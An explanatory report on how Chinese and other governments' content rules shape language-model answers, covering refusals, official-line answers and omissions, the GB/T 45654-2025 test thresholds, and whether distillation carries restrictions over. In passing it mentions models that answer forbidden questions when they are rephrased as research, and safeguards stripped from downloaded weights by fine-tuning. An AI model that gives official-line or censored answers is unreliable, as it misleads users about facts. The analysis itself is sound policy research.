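# State-mandated content rules in national language models and their spread through distillation

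## How language models are trained, released and copied

A large language model is a computer program that writes text in response to text. Its developer trains it on examples rather than writing its answers. Some governments now impose content rules, which are legal requirements about what those answers may contain. China's rules go furthest into political speech. Its measures on generative AI have required such systems to uphold "core socialist values" since August 2023, according to *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026). China also supplies many of the models that companies in other countries download and build on, so rules made for Chinese services could also affect answers elsewhere.

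In July 2026 the news outlet Semafor reported on a test of that possibility by CTGT, an AI company in San Francisco. Researchers asked a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek about detention camps for Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in western China. The model's answer was that there was no evidence the camps existed. The researchers then put the same question to a second model, which CTGT had trained on the DeepSeek model's outputs. Its answer was that evidence shows the Chinese state held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

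One pair of answers is weak evidence, but it helps distinguish three questions: what the rules require, how released models answer, and what carries over from one model to another. A developer may restrict more or less than the law requires, and a copy may lack a restriction that the original has.

### Refusals, official-line answers and omissions

A political restriction is the behaviour that a content rule on political speech produces in a model. Its bluntest form is the refusal, an answer that declines to address the question. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) studied R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025. When they asked it to discuss the historical significance of Tiananmen Square, where the Chinese army crushed protests in 1989, it returned "I am sorry, I cannot answer that question", followed by a line about being a helpful and harmless assistant.

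An official-line answer repeats a government's position in place of the information asked for. When the same researchers asked R1 about the historical context of Taiwan's independence movement, the reply described Taiwan as "an inalienable part of China's sacred territory since ancient times." It included a hopeful statement about reunification but nothing about how the movement arose. The DeepSeek model's answer on the Uyghur camps also fits best in this category. Most of the restricted answers that Naseh and colleagues collected from R1 were official-line answers, so counting only refusals would make R1 seem much less restricted than it is.

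Omission is harder to spot. The model answers the question but leaves out key facts that are unwelcome to a government. When Pan and Xu asked a Chinese model about internet censorship in China, it answered that the government manages the internet "in accordance with the law" and did not mention the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites. A reader who had never heard of the Great Firewall would have no reason to think anything was missing.

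These categories overlap. The answer about the internet both omits information and reads like a government statement. Pan and Xu also found replies that disputed the question's premise. When asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, a model replied that no official information in China identified him as one, which is close to an official-line answer. A Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. This could be the result of a restriction or an ordinary error. Models from outside China also gave completely inaccurate answers to between 6% and 10% of the same questions, so a single fabrication is weak evidence either way.

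Nearly all models refuse to explain how to build a bomb, so Naseh and colleagues separate "global" censorship, which models from many developers share, from "local" censorship, which appears in one developer's model while comparable models answer normally. Only local censorship may reflect a political restriction, and even it can have other causes. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), a study of how models answer questions about political figures, reports high refusal rates for two Russian models when questioned in Russian. Some of those refusals look canned, but the study's scoring sometimes counted a response as a refusal when it only indicated that the model lacked information about the person.

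### Where training can shape a political answer

Training begins with pretraining. The developer runs a very large amount of text through the model, which at each point assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. DeepSeek trained V4 Flash, the 284-billion-weight model used in CTGT's experiment, on 32 trillion tokens, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026). For the largest models, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The result is a base model, the term for any model from which further training starts.

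A developer can influence political answers at this stage by choosing the text. Filtering out accounts of a massacre, for example, would leave a model with little to report about it. Governments can cause similar gaps without any decision by the developer, because they shape what text is available to collect. Pan and Xu point out that decades of censorship have left some subjects, including collective protest, largely absent from Chinese-language text. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied the opposite effect, in which governments add text. They found state-coordinated media in openly available training collections, ran pretraining experiments and audited commercial models. They concluded that a government's control of its media influences what models write.

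Pan and Xu reasoned that if pretraining text were the main cause of the restrictions in Chinese models, the restrictions should be much heavier in Chinese than in English. They found more refusals in Chinese, but the gap between languages was far smaller than the gap between Chinese and foreign models. This makes it hard to explain the restrictions by pretraining text alone, though the study was observational and does not prove that developers restricted the models deliberately.

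A pretrained model continues text fluently but is not yet a good assistant. The next stage is fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, typically questions paired with the answers a good assistant would give. Fine-tuning is probably the most direct way to add a political restriction. The developer can write a question about Tiananmen Square, pair it with a refusal, and add the pair to the set. This need not take much effort. In *The political preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) moved models to chosen positions on the political spectrum by fine-tuning them on what he calls modest amounts of politically aligned data.

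Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model now produces its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Software can check the result of a sum or a computer program, but somebody has to decide what counts as a good essay on Taiwan. For tasks that are hard to verify, DeepSeek-AI uses written scoring guides and has the model under training act as the grader. Such a guide could reward accuracy, courtesy or agreement with a government, and the training method would be the same.

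Developers in countries without content rules also make political choices at these stages. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, had 19 models describe 3,991 politically relevant people and compared how favourable the descriptions were. The models differed by region of origin, and American models also differed markedly from one another. A slant in a model's answers therefore does not by itself show that a law caused it.

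A restriction added in fine-tuning should be easier to undo than one caused by gaps in the pretraining text. A model that learned in fine-tuning to refuse questions about an event may well still hold the facts in its weights, so further training would only have to remove the refusal. If the pretraining text lacked any account of the event, the model cannot describe it even when it does not refuse, and it would have to be taught the facts.

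### Services and downloads

Developers let others use a finished model in two main ways. They can offer it as a service, keeping the model on their own computers while users reach it through an app or send it requests from other software. Or they can publish the weights for anyone to download, run and alter, which makes it an open-weight model. The V4 models are open-weight, as was the earlier R1. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes Chinese developers as particularly important providers of open-weight models.

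The operator of a model offered as a service can add a service filter, software that blocks certain questions or answers without changing the model. Someone who downloads the weights does not get that filter, so any remaining restriction is in the weights themselves. R1 was notable because earlier reports had mostly concerned chatbots on the web, whereas Naseh and colleagues found that R1's restrictions persisted when they considered the model as a private user would run it, without DeepSeek's service. They believed it to be the first case of its kind.

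Publishing a model's weights is also irreversible. An operator can loosen or tighten the restrictions on its own service overnight, but it cannot recall weights that thousands of people have copied, or make them install a new version. A government that changes its content rules can therefore have them applied to the service immediately, but not to the existing copies.

An "open-weight" release includes less than an "open source" one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers commonly publish the weights but withhold the training data and code. An outsider can therefore run the model as often as they like, but can only infer from its answers whether its fine-tuning set contained a refusal about Tiananmen Square.

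### Two ways to make a derivative model

A company that wants a specialized model, such as a bank that needs one for pricing options, can avoid paying for pretraining by continuing to train someone else's weights. According to Semafor, the American company Cursor built its coding model Composer 2 this way from Kimi 2.5, a model by the Chinese developer Moonshot. The search company Perplexity made R1-1776 by further training R1 to try to remove its political restrictions. A model made this way starts with everything in the base model's weights, including any restrictions, and it is unclear how much of that remains after the new training.

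The bank's other option is distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The bank sends the teacher many questions, keeps the answers, and fine-tunes a model of its choice on the pairs. This can take little data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions capable models that researchers made with as few as 1,000 examples from a stronger one. Both options produce a derivative model, one that comes from another's weights, another's outputs, or both.

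In the simplest form of distillation, training minimises the student's surprise at the teacher's answers. If *x* is a question and *y* is the teacher's answer, with tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, the quantity to minimise is

L(θ) = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁ ; θ)

where θ stands for the student's weights and p is the probability the student gives to the teacher's next token, given the question and the answer so far. If the student already gives that token a probability of 0.9, the token adds about 0.1 to the total. If the student gives it 0.01, the token adds about 4.6. The pressure to change thus falls mostly where student and teacher differ. Ordinary fine-tuning uses the same sum, with answers from any source. The question itself adds nothing to it: Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *SLAI T-Rex*, who continued the training of DeepSeek's V4 models, describe applying the adjustment only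 to the target answer.

The formula doesn't measure whether an answer is true. If the training set pairs a question about Taiwan with an official-line answer, the total falls as the student learns to reproduce that answer, just as it falls when the student learns to reproduce a correct calculation. If the training set covers only finance, no part of the total concerns Taiwan. But the same weights produce all of a model's answers, so training on finance might still change an answer about Taiwan, and only experiments can show whether it does.

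The formula also has no term for the teacher's weights, so a student can have a different base model from its teacher. Only text has to pass between them. *Stepwise-Querying* (2026) describes an experiment that used two Chinese teachers, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, as "black-box text generators", with no access to their weights, probabilities or hidden reasoning. A trainer who has the teacher's weights can copy it more closely. In the last stage of making V4, DeepSeek-AI trained a single student to match the probabilities that more than ten of the company's own specialist teachers gave to every possible next token. This method also gives the student information about words a teacher was likely to produce but didn't.

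CTGT's student had a DeepSeek teacher and was built on GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from the American company OpenAI, according to *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*, a post by CTGT's founder under the name cgorlla. DeepSeek had done something similar with R1, using about 800,000 samples to train six smaller students, four of them based on Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba and two on Llama models from the American company Meta. If a Qwen-based student refuses a question about Tiananmen Square, the refusal might come from DeepSeek's outputs or from Alibaba's weights. A Llama-based student is the better test of what distillation passes on, because only its teacher is Chinese.

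## What Chinese law requires of a model's answers

A company that offers a chatbot to the public in mainland China must comply with a short, vague regulation and a long, precise technical standard, neither of which names any forbidden event or person. Seven government agencies issued the regulation, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (the Measures), in July 2023. The standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. It turns the regulation's general phrases into numerical requirements, including how many test questions a model may fail.

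### The Interim Measures

The content rule is in Article 4. According to AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), an English translation in a database of AI laws, anyone who provides or uses such a service must "uphold the Core Socialist Values". These are twelve official ideals, among them patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. The article also bans content that other laws prohibit, and gives examples:

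- calls to overthrow the state or its socialist system
- threats to the country's security or interests, and anything "harming the nation's image"
- calls for separatism, and content that weakens national unity or social stability
- support for terrorism or extremism
- hatred of or discrimination against ethnic groups, and violent or obscene material
- false and harmful information

Many countries restrict incitement to terrorism, but a ban on "harming the nation's image" is much more open-ended. An accurate account of a massacre could violate it, because Article 4 has no exception for true statements. A later clause of the same article requires providers to make generated content more accurate and reliable, but the Measures don't specify what a provider should do when an accurate answer would harm the nation's image.

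Other articles give providers reasons to be cautious. Article 9 makes a provider responsible as the producer of the content, so it can't shift responsibility for an answer to the user. Article 14 requires a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating it, report it to the authorities and correct the problem by measures "such as model optimization training". A provider may therefore need to change the model itself as well as block individual answers.

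Article 2 limits the Measures to services offered to the public in mainland China. A company that develops a model or uses one internally is exempt if it doesn't offer a service to that public. Foreign services that reach mainland users are covered, and under Article 20 the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), can have other agencies take "technical measures" against those that don't comply.

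Article 21 of the Measures applies the penalties in existing laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information, and the Measures set no fines of their own. Where those laws have no penalty, the authorities can warn or publicly criticise a provider, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service. Suspension is probably a bigger threat than a fine to a company whose main product is a chatbot.

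### Filing a service before launch

Article 17 applies to services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", a phrase broad enough to cover most public chatbots. Their providers must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), an overview from the Chinese law firm Han Kun, traces the filing system to rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect in March 2022, before the Measures.

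"Filing" works more like a licence than a formality. According to *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, Bit Wise's explainer on a 2024 draft of the standard, a developer submits its rules for labelling training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. The authorities also get access to the model before launch and run their own tests, so good results on the developer's tests are necessary for approval but not sufficient.

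By the end of 2025, 748 services had completed the national filing, 446 of them during that year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) puts the total at 796 by the end of February 2026. By then, another 481 applications had registered with a local office, a lighter procedure open to products that send their users' questions to a model someone else has already filed. The CAC added 72 filings and 49 registrations in March and April, Digital Policy Alert reports.

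### Additions up to 2026

The main new content rule since 2023 concerns AI companions. Five agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services on 10 April 2026, effective 15 July. The new measures cover services that simulate a person's personality and communication style to provide ongoing emotional interaction. A client briefing from the law firm Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), lists the prohibitions in Article 8. Most of the political prohibitions repeat Article 4 of the 2023 Measures. One addition is a ban on "historical nihilism", the Communist Party's term for accounts of the past that contradict its own. Article 11 requires training data to comply with socialist core values, whereas the 2023 Measures imposed that duty on the service.

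A provider of such a service must submit a safety assessment before launch and another when the service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. Serious violations carry fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, or up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) if they harm someone's life or health.

These rules change little for the answers this report covers. They exclude question-answering services, work assistants, customer service, education and research, so a general assistant that explains Chinese history remains under the 2023 Measures. The rules mainly target emotional dependence and harm to children. Carnegie Endowment (2026), commenting on the draft, called it a significant expansion beyond the early focus on content controls.

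Other additions also leave the 2023 Measures in force. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026) lists new rules on ethics reviews and a draft regulation on digital humans, both from the spring of 2026. China still had no general AI law that summer. At the end of July the state planning agency promised to speed up work on one, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the Beijing law firm Merits & Tree.

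### The national standard, step by step

GB/T marks a recommended national standard, which is not legally binding in itself. However, this standard's introduction links it to filing, and a developer that ignored it would have to convince the regulator some other way. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation by a research centre at Georgetown University, lists about forty organisations that drafted the standard. They include DeepSeek, whose own services are expected to meet it, as well as Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, the China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), Fudan University and a research institute of the police ministry.

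The first requirements concern training data. Before collecting from a source, which can be a website, a data supplier or an open dataset, the developer must check a random sample. If more than 5% of the content contains "illegal and unhealthy" information, the developer may not collect from that source. The developer must check again after collection, and then filter everything that remains. Because the limit applies to whole sources, it can also exclude content unrelated to politics. For example, if 6% of the articles on a foreign newspaper's website harm China's national image, the developer may not collect its football results either.

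The standard defines training data as all data used directly in training, including in the later stages. A Chinese developer that fine-tuned a model on another model's answers would have to put those answers through the same checks.

An appendix sorts the risks into 31 types. Eight are violations of socialist core values and largely repeat Article 4 of the Measures. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as defamation. The last two, serious inaccuracy and unhelpfulness, apply to services with higher safety requirements, such as medical information. Only the first group is mainly political, and it also includes terrorism and pornography.

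The developer then prepares its testing materials. It needs a library of at least 10,000 keywords, with at least 200 for each of the eight core-values risks and 100 for each kind of discrimination, and updates it at least weekly. It also needs three banks of questions, updated at least monthly:

- **General test questions:** at least 2,000, covering all 31 risks. Each core-values or discrimination risk needs at least 50 questions and each of the others at least 20.
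- **Questions the model should refuse:** at least 500, covering the 17 core-values and discrimination risks with at least 20 questions each.
- **Questions the model should not refuse:** at least 500. They must cover China's system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnicity, geography, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age, occupation and health, with at least 20 questions on each.

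These minimums leave the developer much freedom. Only 400 of the 2,000 general questions must cover the eight core-values risks, and 870 can be about any of the risks. The standard contains no sample questions, so each developer also decides which events and people its tests mention.

Appendix B sets out how to use these materials. The table shows the smallest sample for each test and how many failures a developer could have at that size.

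| Test | Smallest sample | Result needed | Failures allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type (text, images and so on) | at least 96% acceptable | 160 |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | at least 98% acceptable | 2 in 100 |
| Answers to general questions, checked by people | 1,000 questions | at least 90% acceptable | 100 |
| Answers to general questions, checked by software | 1,000 questions | at least 90% acceptable | 100 |
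| Questions to refuse | 300 questions | at least 95% refused | 15 |
| Questions not to refuse | 300 questions | at most 5% refused | 15 |

An answer is acceptable if it contains none of the 31 risks. The standard doesn't define a refusal, so it's unclear whether a reply that changes the subject or recites a slogan counts as one.

### What changed from the 2024 version

Nearly all these numbers come from a technical document that the same standards committee released in February 2024. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a translation of that document, has the same 5% limit per source, 31 risks, question banks and refusal thresholds on samples of 300. The legal form changed more than the content. The refusal thresholds, which were requirements in the main text in 2024, moved in 2025 to an appendix marked "for reference". The 90% rate and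 the duty to answer ordinary questions are still in the main text.

The 2024 document was also more explicit about how a filing could go ahead despite a failed test. The developer recorded whether it conformed to each provision. If it did not, it could show that another measure had the same effect or describe how it planned to meet the requirement later. If the assessment was done in-house, at least three responsible people, including the company's legal representative, had to sign it.

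The final standard omits three clauses from 2024 that bear on political answers. One barred developers from training on information that Chinese law blocks online. Another required them to test users' input in every conversation to guide the model towards "positive" content. The third required a provider building on another company's base model to choose one that had been filed. Some readers took this clause as a ban on foreign models such as Meta's Llama, according to Bit Wise, while some Chinese lawyers thought a company could still get approval if it fine-tuned the foreign model enough to comply. The clause's removal makes the lawyers' view easier to defend.

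### What a pass on 300 questions shows

Suppose a developer draws 300 questions that its model should refuse and 300 that it should answer. The model passes if it answers no more than 15 of the first set and refuses no more than 15 of the second.

A pass doesn't show that the model's true failure rate is below 5%. Let *q* be the share of all such questions on which the model would fail. If the developer draws the 300 at random from a very large bank, the chance of passing one of the tests is

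P(pass) = Σₖ₌₀¹⁵ C(300, k) qᵏ (1 − q)³⁰⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(300, k) is the number of ways to choose which *k* questions fail. This gives:

| True failure rate | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 3% | 98% |
| 4% | 85% |
| 5% | 57% |
| 6% | 28% |
| 7% | 10% |
| 8% | 3% |

A model that wrongly answers 7% of the questions it should refuse still has about a 10% chance of passing. A model exactly at the 5% limit on both tests passes both only about a third of the time, if the results are independent. If a model passes with exactly 15 failures, the 95% confidence interval for its true failure rate runs from about 3% to 8%. A careful developer would therefore aim for a failure rate well below 5%.

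It would have a second reason to do so. According to Bit Wise, the data company NetEase, which sells compliance services, reported that provincial CAC offices often demand higher scores than the published ones. NetEase recommended a refusal rate of at least 97% and a bank of 5,000 to 10,000 general questions. A 97% threshold allows nine failures on 300 questions, so a model with a true failure rate of 5% would pass this stricter test only about 7% of the time.

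If the bank holds only the minimum of 500 questions, the sample covers three fifths of it and gives a fairly exact measure of how the model does on the whole bank. But the developer wrote those questions, so a good score may reveal little about how the model answers users' questions. The tests also don't require anyone to try to trick the model. Bit Wise notes that a model could pass them and still answer a forbidden question when a user rephrases it as academic research.

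### Why a filter is not enough

The standard tests the model itself, so a developer cannot meet it just by putting a service filter in front of an unrestricted model. The 90% rate applies to "model-generated content", which a note defines as the model's direct output, before any other processing. If the raw model gives unacceptable answers to 200 of 1,000 test questions, it fails, even if a filter would have blocked all 200. The 2024 document had the same definition.

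Filters are still necessary, because a model can meet the 90% threshold and still give up to 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000. Providers must check users' input with keywords, classification models or other means, and warn users that repeated illegal input can lead to suspension. For models that run on a phone, the standard requires a keyword-based check on the device, with regular updates. Some of the restriction has to be in the model's weights, since they produce the raw output, and this matters for open-weight models.

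The 31 risks include copyright infringement and age discrimination, so a model's political answers are only part of its score. If the general bank meets only the minimum numbers, core-values questions could make up a fifth of it. A random sample of 1,000 questions would then contain about 200 of them, and a model could fail half of those and still reach 90% if it answered everything else perfectly. Such a model would probably fail the separate refusal test, but the thresholds for that test are given in the appendix for reference only.

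### Why the duty to answer favours the official line

The main text of the standard forbids a model from avoiding unacceptable answers by refusing every question about Chinese politics. A model must refuse questions that are "obviously extreme" or that obviously invite illegal content, and must answer all others. The bank of questions not to refuse has to include questions about China's political system and history.

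If a model refuses to answer a question such as "How does China choose its leaders?", the refusal counts against it in one test. An answer that dwells on the absence of competitive national elections might count against it in the other, as harm to the national image. An answer that gives the official line passes both tests, and so does one that leaves out the absence of elections, as long as the rest of it is harmless. The standard also calls for answers that conform to "mainstream perception", which favors the same kinds of answers.

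This is an inference from the text. Nothing in the standard orders a developer to repeat the government's position, and the drafters may have included the duty to answer mainly to keep chatbots useful. The developer also writes the questions, so it can limit what the model has to answer. It can put a question about the 1989 killings in the bank to be refused and one about the Great Wall in the bank to be answered. The results for DeepSeek's R1 fit the inference reasonably well, since most of the restricted answers that Naseh and colleagues collected followed the official line. But the same pattern could have arisen without the standard, for instance if the people who wrote the fine-tuning examples relied on official sources.

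### Weights published abroad

The Measures don't mention open-weight models, so it is uncertain whether they apply when a Chinese company publishes weights on a foreign website. The text suggests they don't. It regulates services to the mainland public and defines a provider as someone who uses generative AI to provide such a service, including through a programmable interface, whereas someone who only publishes weights isn't answering users' questions. *平衡与发展* (段, 蔡 and 金, 2023), another commentary from Han Kun, notes that after comments on a stricter draft, the final text expressly excluded research, development and use that involve no service to the mainland public.

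According to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*, the draft of the later rules on AI companions similarly did not cover products aimed at overseas users.

The case is less clear when people in China can download the same file, or when a Chinese company uses it in a public service. That company must comply, and Article 7 requires it to use base models from "lawful sources", a phrase the Measures don't define. Regulators also had nine open-source training datasets taken down in the first half of 2026, according to Merits & Tree, whose summary doesn't identify the datasets or explain what was wrong with them. The summary lists no comparable action against published weights.

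So a Chinese developer could probably publish an unrestricted model abroad without breaking the Measures, although China's other laws would still apply to the company. But it has little reason to. If it also runs a service at home, it needs a model whose raw output passes the tests. It can publish that model abroad at no extra cost, whereas an unrestricted edition would require it to train, test and maintain a second model and take some political risk. The restrictions in exported weights may therefore be a by-product of domestic rules that do not apply to exports. This would explain why R1's downloadable weights contain restrictions, but it is a guess about the developer's motives.

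### How far the rules are enforced

The authorities enforce the duty to file. In April 2026 the CAC began a campaign against abuses of AI whose targets included unfiled models and weak content filtering. By early July it had acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products and removed over six million pieces of illegal information, according to Merits & Tree. Huawei added a check for filings to its app store. Foreign companies must file too. On 15 July the CAC announced that seven AI services for phones, including Apple's and Samsung's, had completed their filing.

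These totals show that the regulator is active, but not how strictly it judges political answers. The campaign also covered missing labels on AI-generated content and data poisoning, where someone plants false material for models to learn from. Merits & Tree doesn't break the totals down by offence, so the number of products the regulator acted against over a political answer could be large or very small.

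Enforcement of the training data rules is probably weaker. A regulator can test a chatbot by asking it questions, but checking trillions of words of training text is much harder. Bit Wise cites an anonymous technology worker in Beijing who argued that companies may use non-compliant data and hide it. It also cites several Chinese lawyers who thought the rules on tracing data and protecting copyright were hard to enforce. CSET also questions how enforceable the stricter parts of the standard are when Chinese companies compete fiercely and release models quickly.

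A developer under time pressure would therefore do best to focus on the model's answers, which are what the regulator can see. The developer can change them late in training without rebuilding the pretraining data.

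## What other governments require of a model's answers

The European Union, the United States and Russia also have rules on what AI models produce, but none of them makes every public chatbot pass a political test before launch. The EU bans AI systems that make two kinds of sexual material. The US government sets political conditions only for the language models it buys. Russia's official check of a model's "values" comes closest to China's rules, but developers who don't want state support can ignore it.

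The table compares these rules with China's as of early December 2026. It includes Germany's ban on Holocaust denial, which is much older than chatbots, as an example of a democracy restricting a factual claim.

| | European Union | Germany | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Companies that supply or use AI systems | Anyone who speaks in public | Suppliers of language models to federal agencies | Developers who want "sovereign" or "national" status | Services open to the mainland public |
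| What is restricted | Sexual images, video and audio made without consent; child abuse material | A false factual claim | Untruthful answers and ideological slant | Conflict with Russian law or "traditional values" | Political viewpoints, including true statements, and much else |
| When the check comes | After release | After the statement | Before purchase, then after users' reports | Before the state grants the status | Before launch, then continuously |
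| What is tested | Whether safeguards are adequate | One particular statement | The supplier's documents, sometimes its bias tests | The model's compliance; procedure still in draft | Training data and answers to question banks |
| Penalty | Up to €35 million or 7% of turnover | Up to five years in prison, or a fine | Loss of the contract | No status and no benefits | Orders to correct, suspension |
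| Open weights | Covered, with lighter duties after release | No special rule | Exempt if the licence is free and open-source | Covered if the developer seeks the status | Probably not, unless used in a public service |

### Europe's bans on sexual material

In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two practices to the list of those banned by the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. One is supplying or using a system that makes or alters realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's consent. The other concerns systems that make child sexual abuse material. Both bans took effect on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The legal commentator Jarovsky (2026) writes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that the maximum fine is €35 million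 or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

These bans mostly don't cover chatbots that only write text, but they matter for the many that can also produce pictures. The first concerns images, video, audio "or similar material", and the second takes its definitions from a 2011 directive on visual depictions and live performances.

A supplier breaks the law if it builds a system for this purpose, or if the material is a foreseeable result that users can reproduce without "significant technical modification" and the supplier lacks adequate safeguards. For example, when users of an image generator find a prompt that undresses the people in ordinary photographs, the supplier is in breach if it had no reasonable protection against this, but not merely because one user got past a good filter. The supplier must also correct any misuse that it observes or that others report.

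The regulation's preamble gives examples of safeguards: cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, and detecting abuse. A Chinese developer would use the same tools to restrict political answers. But the EU lets suppliers choose their tools, and a supplier could probably comply with a service filter alone if the filter worked well enough. The Chinese standard, by contrast, measures the model's raw output. The EU also sets no pass mark. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. This is more flexible than a limit of 15 failures in 300 questions, but it leaves suppliers less certain that they have done enough.

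Testing these safeguards means trying to make the system produce child abuse material, which would normally be a crime. The preamble therefore allows such attempts where national law recognises a defence for legitimate work, including tests of whether a system complies with the ban.

The bans cover open-weight models too, but a supplier can't repair copies that users have already downloaded. The preamble therefore calls only for corrections that are reasonable given how the supplier released the system. The supplier also isn't responsible for results that require significant technical modification. The regulation doesn't define that phrase, so it's unclear whether it covers a user who removes a downloaded model's safeguards by fine-tuning, which can be quick and cheap.

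The EU's lawmakers accepted that the bans restrict expression. The preamble calls them "justified interferences" and explains that they are narrow, excluding cartoonish depictions, unidentifiable people, and material whose subject has consented. Digital rights groups have objected to the process more than the aim. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) describes the bans as rushed and objects that companies may still export AI systems that are illegal in the EU.

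### Illegal speech under general law

None of this concerns political speech, which European countries regulate mainly through laws that apply to everyone. Section 130 of the German Criminal Code makes it a crime to publicly deny, approve of or play down the Nazi genocide in a way likely to disturb the peace. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

Section 130 is hard to apply to a model. A prosecutor would have to show that a reply to one user counts as a public statement, which is doubtful, and that someone at the company had the required intent. The law applies more directly to a person who posts the reply on social media. A German developer has good reasons to train its model not to deny the Holocaust, but the law doesn't require the developer to test the model, submit it to an official or make it praise the German constitution.

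The EU's Digital Services Act goes a little further for very large online platforms and search engines, whose operators must assess and reduce risks such as the spread of illegal content. When a chatbot is part of such a platform, authorities start from these risk assessments and the accompanying audits under the EU's July 2026 regulation. Both concern how the company manages a risk across millions of answers, so a single illegal answer wouldn't necessarily be a violation.

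Other democracies also rely on general law. Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and colleagues (2025) compared AI legislation in six jurisdictions for The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University. India had no dedicated AI law at the time, and its existing laws applied to generative AI. The researchers saw a risk there that companies would remove lawful speech and officials would enforce the law selectively. In South Korea, which had adopted a general AI law, they found that strict defamation rules had curtailed online speech, including AI-written text. Brazil's parliament was considering a bill that named free expression as a guiding principle, but critics feared its vague definitions would discourage lawful speech.

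Rules enforced only after a complaint can still lead developers to make their models cautious in advance. If a company is liable for its model's illegal answers but faces no penalty for withholding lawful ones, its cheapest policy is to withhold too much. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies this argument, which legal scholars call collateral censorship, to Chinese developers. The argument would also apply to an Indian or Korean developer facing a vague defamation law, and the effect would grow with the size of the penalty.

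### American rules for government purchases

President Trump's executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", signed on 23 July 2025, is probably the most openly political content rule in a Western democracy. It sets two principles for the language models that federal agencies buy. The White House budget office (OMB) explained how to apply them that December in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025).

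The first principle, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", forbids it to manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of such a dogma, but OMB's statement of the principle omits the example.

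The neutrality principle only forbids developers from intentionally encoding partisan judgments, so a slant that a model picked up from its pretraining text would not obviously violate it. It also exempts judgments that the user asks for or can readily see. A model can therefore write a partisan speech on request, and a developer could perhaps even instruct its model to favour one side if users could easily read the instruction.

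Agencies enforce the principles through contracts. Every request for bids since 11 December 2025 has had to include them, and agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The Department of Energy (2026) passed the requirement on to its own purchasing staff in May. At a minimum, a supplier must provide:

- its policy on acceptable use
- a document describing the model, the system or the training data
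- guidance for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles

An agency can ask for more if it thinks the intended use calls for it. The supplier might have to disclose the standing instructions it gives the model, the kinds of output it filters, or the results of its own bias tests. OMB suggests testing with pairs of prompts on political topics, but it doesn't supply any questions or set a passing score. It also tells agencies to avoid demanding model weights where they can. If a supplier refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

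Under the optional list, an agency may ask about any training done outside the United States and any changes made to comply with another government's regulations. A company selling a product built on DeepSeek's weights might therefore have to explain how Chinese content rules had affected the model. It may not know, since it didn't train the base model. OMB accepts that suppliers further from the original developer will usually have less information.

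Agencies don't have to apply the requirements to models they obtain under a free, open-source licence, although OMB tells them to check such models against the principles before use. Under this guidance alone, an agency that downloaded a Chinese model would therefore face fewer formal requirements than one that bought an American product built on that model.

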